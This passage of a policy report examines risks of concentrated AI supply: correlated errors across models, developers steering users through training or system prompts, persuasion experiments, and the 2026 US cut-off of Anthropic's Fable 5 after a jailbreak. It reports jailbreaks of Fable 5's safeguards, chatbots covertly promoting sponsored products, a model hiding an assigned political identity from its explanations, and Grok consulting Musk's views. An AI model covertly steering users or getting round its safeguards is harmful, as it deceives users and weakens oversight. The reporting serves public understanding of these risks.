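Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, that users of a shared system may never discover its mistakes. Suppose people choose between two treatments, always picking the one with the better record so far, and the better treatment happens to do badly in its first few trials. If everyone uses the same records, they may abandon it for good. If several groups keep separate records, some will probably have better luck with it and keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to end up wrong about which option is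 better. In practice, large platforms reduce this risk by deliberately showing some users results that look second-best.

### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

A buyer who worries about shared errors might use models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models err independently. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so models that erred at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the first leaderboard, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with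 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues found no public sign of a connection between them.

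Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Some of these applicants were presumably poor fits whom competent human recruiters would also have rejected, so the models' errors explain only part of the gap.

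Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers, a job developers give them when training other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

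Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For the three frontier models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. More judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar limit for a panel of nine models, which provided about as much information as two independent ones.

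If the failures of two banks with different suppliers had a correlation of 0.56, there would be about a 1.1% chance that both failed in the same year. The chance would be 2% if they used the same model and 0.04% if their failures were independent. The judges' errors don't measure how often payment systems fail, but they suggest that a second supplier might remove less than half of the risk of a joint failure.

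Models also shared errors in tests on law and software. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 23 models and traced their failures to a few recurring kinds of bug.

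How much of this counts as monoculture depends partly on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated models will tend to miss the same ones. An error in a test's answer key would also make good models seem to share a mistake. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by checking which items weaker models got wrong, and on their main test the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation, though they did not identify the cause.

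### Single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, warns that widespread reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure". A fault in one model can affect healthcare, finance and education at once. The review adds that separately developed models may also share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways.

Financial regulators have particular reason to worry, because banks and lenders have made the same mistake together before. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who say that lenders assessed credit in similar ways, and that their methods failed together when economic conditions changed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a potential risk to the whole financial system, according to *The AI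 Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reached similar conclusions. The UK Treasury can designate companies as "critical third parties", which brings them under direct supervision, if their failure would threaten the British financial system.

Existing rules deal with outages better than with wrong answers. British financial firms have to set a limit on disruption to each important service and show that they can stay within it. Shelby gives the example of a model that assesses loan applications and gets worse as the bank takes on a new kind of customer. The model still replies on time, so monitoring only for downtime doesn't reveal the problem, and the bank keeps making bad loans.

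In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The service kept running, but it flattered its users and endorsed poor ideas. According to *AI in Government*, a LessWrong post by prue (2025), OpenAI attributed the fault partly to a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had no specific test for this fault before release. The flattery was crude enough to notice easily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A subtler fault, such as a slight tendency to underestimate one kind of credit risk, could last much longer.

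Even when a failure is obvious, it can be hard to tell whether AI caused it. In March 2026, Amazon's online shop broke down several times within days, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, internal documents linked the breakdowns to changes engineers had made with AI help, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

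### Whether variety is safer

A shared model is easier to repair. If researchers find a way to make it leak customers' data, its developer can fix the fault once for everybody. With ten models, each developer has to find and fix its own version of the fault, and the slowest developer's customers stay exposed longest. Using several models may not keep an attacker out in the meantime, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure.

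But a central update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as an update to GPT-4o did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is also difficult to fix a deployed model without interrupting its users' work. A bank that has adjusted its procedures to the old model's behaviour may have to test everything again.

Variety also has a drawback if the alternatives are worse. Suppose the ten banks could avoid sharing a model only by using independent systems that each fail 3% of the time. The expected number of failures would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. The shared model would be the better choice if ten simultaneous failures did ten times the damage of one, but the worse choice if they did more than about 15 times the damage. If a flaw shared by the weaker systems caused one of their three percentage points of failure, that threshold would rise to about 20. The damage from a joint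 failure of a whole country's payment systems could easily exceed either threshold, but the damage from ten marketing departments publishing the same clumsy slogan probably would not.

The measurements show a similar trade-off between variety and accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote became slightly more accurate, at 91.5%. But the three best models on their own reached 93.3%. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98% of the questions. Still, variety need not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual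 cases.

A second supplier helps much more with outages than with shared mistakes. If a bank's main model goes down or is withdrawn under a government order, the bank needs another that is running, and it hardly matters that both would misjudge the same loan applications. However, the replacement has to run on different servers. After the October 2025 outage, a bank with two AI suppliers would have had good reason to check whether both used the same Amazon region.

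## Can whoever controls a widely used model steer the people who rely on it?

The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 was an accident, but a developer could use the same process to change a model's answers on purpose. Experiments suggest that this could influence users. One conversation with a model that argues for a political position typically moves people several points towards it on a 100-point scale. Writing assistants with a built-in slant also shift opinions, and most users don't notice it. Much of the effect of a conversation fades within months, but these experiments usually lasted minutes, and a widely used model could nudge the same people every day for years.

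### How a developer can change the answers

The changes hardest for outsiders to see happen in training, when a developer chooses the texts a model learns from and then rewards some kinds of answers over others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training. One moved people's political opinions 3.5 points further than the other. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data or rewards, and testing may miss a disposition, such as a secret loyalty, that appears only in rare situations.

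Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Anyone can compare ChatGPT's behaviour with that document, but people outside the company can't check whether OpenAI also rewarded behaviour during training that the document leaves out.

A quicker method is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the developer's software places before each user's message. An edit can affect all users within minutes. Users normally don't see the prompt, although people have sometimes tricked chatbots into revealing it. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 news story, found few major developers besides xAI and Anthropic that published their system prompts.

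If a model searches the web, its developer can influence which sources it finds and relies on. Users can check the sources that an answer cites, but they don't see the ones it leaves out. Refusals are much easier to detect, because a journalist can put the same question to several models and report which ones decline. A model that argues well for one side and poorly for the other is harder to spot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

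### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and for several hours it made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because it made these claims in reply to questions on other subjects, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

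xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI never named the person in its statement. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish Grok's system prompts. Grok had also briefly censored some sources in February, and Engadget notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change for that too.

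In July, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt, when he asked which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok's official instructions did not tell it to consult Musk, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

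xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted four days later, was that the model inferred that an AI has no opinions of its own. Because it also had the information that xAI had built it, it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI edited the system prompt and, as The Decoder reports, promised a fix to the model itself.

If xAI's account of the May incident is accurate, one person could change what Grok told the public without the company's approval. Publishing the system prompt makes such a change easier to catch, but it would not have exposed the July behaviour, which did not come from a written instruction to follow Musk. Users noticed it because they could see Grok's searches. Both faults were also crude. If Grok had described one election candidate a little less warmly than another, and only when someone asked about them, the answers would not have looked out of place.

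### Writing assistants with a slant

The Grok episodes show that a model's answers can change for everyone at once, but not whether such changes affect what people believe. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. In one of these groups, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and in the other, that it is bad.

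People with the assistant favourable to social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are small effects by convention. Only 10% of the people who already agreed with their assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

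The slant in people's posts appeared from the first sentence and did not grow as they read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not swayed by good arguments alone. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, that people who write with AI evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas.

Later experiments with 2,582 people also found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

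### Political arguments

In the largest persuasion study, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed simply to be persuasive shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and models instructed to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

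Raw capability mattered less than one might expect. The study estimates that ten times as much computing in training adds only 1.6 points. A small open-weight model rose from 6 to about 9 points, matching one version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A campaign therefore doesn't need a dominant system to argue well, and cheap persuasion could help a small charity as well as a rich party. But campaigns lack the audience that the developer of a dominant system has.

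AI can also change how people intend to vote, though this is harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. This was more than video adverts usually achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that seven newer models outperformed campaign adverts, and that the models had more effect when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

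The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared frontier models with skilled people. Participants had text conversations about British policy without being told whether they were talking to a human. The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the assigned view (points out of 100) |
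|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to a similar length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. But accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

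The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models in these political experiments argued openly for a position. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested covert steering more directly. They secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. With a search tool that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced this only to 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, the figure fell to 41%, still almost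 double the rate for the search tool.

### From an experiment to a population

If a model with a billion users raised the share who hold some view by one percentage point, ten million more people would hold it. Most of the political experiments instead measure the average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point and nobody changed sides, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points. The number of people who change sides depends on how many started near the middle.

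An AI system could decide a close election by changing a small share of votes. Suppose 50 million people vote, 10 million of them ask the same system about the candidates, and its slant causes 2% of those 10 million to switch to the candidate it favors. Each of these 200,000 people takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by 400,000 votes, or 0.8% of the total.

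That estimate assumes the effect lasts until polling day. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect on votes faded by the same proportion, the 200,000 switched votes would become about 30,000. The developer could avoid much of this loss by waiting until the last week of the campaign or by repeating the message. The experiments don't show whether repetition makes the effect grow or only keeps it from fading.

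People must also encounter the argument and pay attention to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that ordinary campaign methods were much easier to scale than chatbot persuasion, and concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies. This limit matters more for a political campaign, which has to find an audience, than for a developer that already has one. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But without being paid, presumably few of them discuss immigration policy for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the 2026 experiments.

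Outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, newspapers and other AI systems. If three equally popular assistants lean in different directions, their effects will partly cancel out, whereas a dominant system would have no AI rival of comparable reach to offset its influence. Some users will resist. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for higher or lower defence spending, and some conservatives who talked to one arguing for lower spending changed the subject or rejected its premises. Users who recognise a slant can also leave if they have an alternative.

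### Would steering come to light?

Most people would not notice being steered. When the chatbot in the e-book experiment concealed its intent, only about 15% of people reported any bias. The figures from Salvi and colleagues imply that roughly 12% of those who used the search tool also reported bias, so a developer or regulator could learn little from the number of complaints.

But one alert user can be enough to expose an obvious bias, as Willison's test of Grok showed, so a crude slant in a model with millions of users will probably be noticed quickly. A developer that wants to avoid detection has to be subtle, which makes the steering less effective. In the e-book experiment, hiding the intent cut the chatbot's advantage over the search tool from 39 percentage points to 18.

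Auditors can look for subtler slants by asking a model many questions and comparing the answers statistically. *Don't Change My View* (2025) built 1,000 pairs of system prompts to test a method for this, many of them pairing a neutral prompt with one that hinted at sympathy for a conspiracy theory. Auditors can't rely on a model's own account of its reasoning. When *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an old model, a political identity, the model mentioned it in 18–89% of its explanations, but in none of them once the instructions said to keep it secret. An audit can also miss a slant that the developer switches on only for certain users or in the last days before an election.

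Exposure restrains a developer only if it has consequences. xAI changed its procedures after May 2025, but it went on to release newer versions of Grok. Its customers may have stayed because the faults were brief or because they didn't much care.

### Governments and firms

A firm that slants its model risks losing users to its competitors. A government can order every supplier in the country to adopt the same slant, so users cannot avoid it by switching between them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A government can also forbid suppliers to reveal such an order. If it controls the press as well, few other sources will contradict the models.

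Governments can also influence models through what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". The order covers only what agencies buy, but a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

Courts and voters can restrain a democratic government, but a private company may not have to explain to the public how it trains its model. People in other countries have less protection from either. They can't vote out the government that gives the developer orders, and they can't easily leave the developer's model if they depend on it. A single dominant system would make such orders easier to carry out, because a government would have to pressure only one company instead of dozens of newspapers and broadcasters.

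## What happens when access to a model is cut off?

A government that can give orders to a company can use that power against the company's foreign customers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this weaponised interdependence in 2019. Many global networks have a few hubs that handle most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system banks use for international payments and internet infrastructure.

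*Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, applies this theory to AI. It describes the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, from which almost every country outside the United States and China gets its most capable AI. Both effects are possible. Customers send an AI supplier their source code, draft contracts and questions, and Anthropic kept customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. A government could demand such data, but in June 2026 the United States used the chokepoint.

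### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards passed requests on some risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure against attack.

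A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on how the government should review such models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before release. According to Compliance Week, a trade publication, the order did not authorise compulsory licences.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

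The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused.

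On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while the public version, Fable 5, stayed off. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds got it back soon afterwards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

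### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable, while Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the order didn't deny this particular capability to anyone abroad.

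This conclusion clearly served Anthropic's interests, but it has some outside support. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

Amazon's finding was probably minor, but officials still had some reason to distrust the safeguards and worry about what else people might find. On the day of the release, a team leader at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

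To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic also promised the government expanded access to future models before release, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. The executive order could not have compelled any of this.

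Anthropic may have been willing to accept some of it anyway. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

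According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the risk of diversion to Russian intelligence is an odd reason to require a licence for every Canadian and Briton, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

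It was also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

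In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) finds the department's authority at least plausible and distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control. The model's parameters fit most easily under the law, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not its ordinary users. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, because the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

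Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls while the suit was pending. Even if a court had eventually ruled against the government, customers would already have lost their access.

Some observers suspected political retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the administration over its dispute with the Pentagon. But retaliation doesn't explain everything, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Still, OpenAI was asked before a general release, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

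### What customers lost

There is little public evidence of the damage. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work "stopped mid-task", but their source is a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of UK hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. Neither claim comes with a count of interrupted projects, an estimate of lost revenue or evidence of harm to patients.

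The damage was probably modest, because customers had good alternatives. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable 5's safeguards diverted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Cyber defenders who lost Mythos 5 could presumably go back to its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Interruptions were most likely at companies whose software called Fable 5 directly or switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. The National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for such connections.

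Suppose again that a model is worth 100 units a day to a user and the substitute 90. Over an 18-day cut-off, the user loses 180 units if the substitute is ready at once and 1,800 if there is none. The real figures surely varied. Anthropic had said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so someone who used it for long research projects lost more than someone who used it to write emails.

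Customers also had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5 before the order. If the order had come a year after the release, many would have adjusted their products to the model and trained their staff to use it. The result might also have been very different if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American developer.

In that last case, the best remaining option for many countries would be a Chinese open-weight model. British and American government testers assessed one of them, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and *Sovereign by necessity?* reports the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The strongest closed models gained full control in about 20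 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

A country that had to defend its networks with Kimi K3 would therefore be at a real disadvantage against an attacker with a leading American model. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary foreign customer would not have had all of the capability they measured even before a cut-off.

### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies at first. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the ban as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support domestic suppliers such as Mistral AI.

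Chinese companies may gain from this too. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says that European and Asian customers began to look for less erratic suppliers, and that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries wary of American AI would probably turn to China. These are predictions by critics of the ban, and they are little evidence of how many customers actually moved.

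Nobody can remotely disable an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computers, but governments can still restrict who may host such models or offer new versions. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 startup founders and companies protested. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case to officials that same week. Every side had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models.

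A second American supplier offers less protection against an export order than against an outage, because the US government can restrict both suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime" in which US officials decide which models go to the public, which go only to approved users and which they ban.

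### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with the world's reliance on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The two argue that this possibility alone led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, because allies can never fully trust a promise of continued access.

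The comparison is a good guide to motives, though Europe was not driven only by fear of being denied access. It also wanted a civilian system and business for its space industry. Allies have more reason to worry about AI, because they have already been through a cut-off.

The GPS precedent is less helpful as a guide to what allies can achieve. Galileo began to offer services in December 2016, more than 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. The delay mattered little because a navigation system has a fairly fixed job, and once Galileo worked, it could do that job for years. AI developers, by contrast, keep raising the standard. If training costs keep growing at the rate since 2020 that *Sovereign by necessity?* cites, a government that matched the frontier once would need about 12 times as much money to match it two years later. Sovereign AI, a country's own capacity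 to build or run models, may therefore have to mean something more modest than a European copy of the best American model.

Using two navigation systems at once is also easier than using two AI systems. Many phones combine GPS and Galileo signals without their owners knowing, while a company that wants a second AI supplier has to test its software with both. But a company that lost access to Fable 5 could open an account with OpenAI the same day, while countries that wanted an alternative to GPS had to launch satellites.

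The United States can also use AI more precisely than GPS to reward friends and punish opponents. A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the United States learns nothing about its owner from the signal. An AI supplier receives every request, can identify each account, and can restore access one customer at a time.

Another precedent from the 1990s is the United States' restriction on exports of strong encryption. People abroad copied the software and the knowledge behind it, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI either. They may well be right over several years, since other developers can build similar models. But Anthropic carried out the order on Fable 5 by turning the service off, and didn't need to recover copies from anyone outside the company.

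### What power the cut-off gave the United States

If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, then disabled it, even for its own customers, within hours of receiving an order. Emerson measures power by the resistance that one party can overcome, so this would be strong evidence that the US government had power over Anthropic, at least for 18 days.

The evidence of power over other countries is weaker. The government's demands concerned Anthropic's safeguards, and published accounts do not describe the government seeking any concession from Britain or France in return for access. The United Arab Emirates, however, has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership that includes a huge AI data-centre campus. Countries that depend on American models might face similar terms in future.

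The cut-off also hurt the United States. According to Rozenshtein, both the government and Anthropic wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic had filed documents for a stock-market listing shortly before the order. The cut-off also lacked the lopsided effect that Hirschman described, because American users lost the model too.

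That loss arose largely because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Its competitors presumably have the same problem, and all of them now have a reason to solve it, since a company that can verify nationality could obey the next order without losing its domestic customers. A government could then cut off a single country without interrupting anyone else's access, which would make the threat less disruptive to carry out and easier to believe.

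## Who has the upper hand when a military relies on one AI supplier?

By early 2026, months before the export order on Fable 5, the US military itself had come to depend on Anthropic, whose Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. A similar conflict between an army and a supplier had already arisen in Ukraine over Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

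### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army began to rely on Starlink soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson corrected this after Musk objected that the coverage had never been on.

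SpaceX also openly restricted how Ukraine could use Starlink. In February 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of it for controlling drones, because SpaceX had never meant it for offensive purposes.

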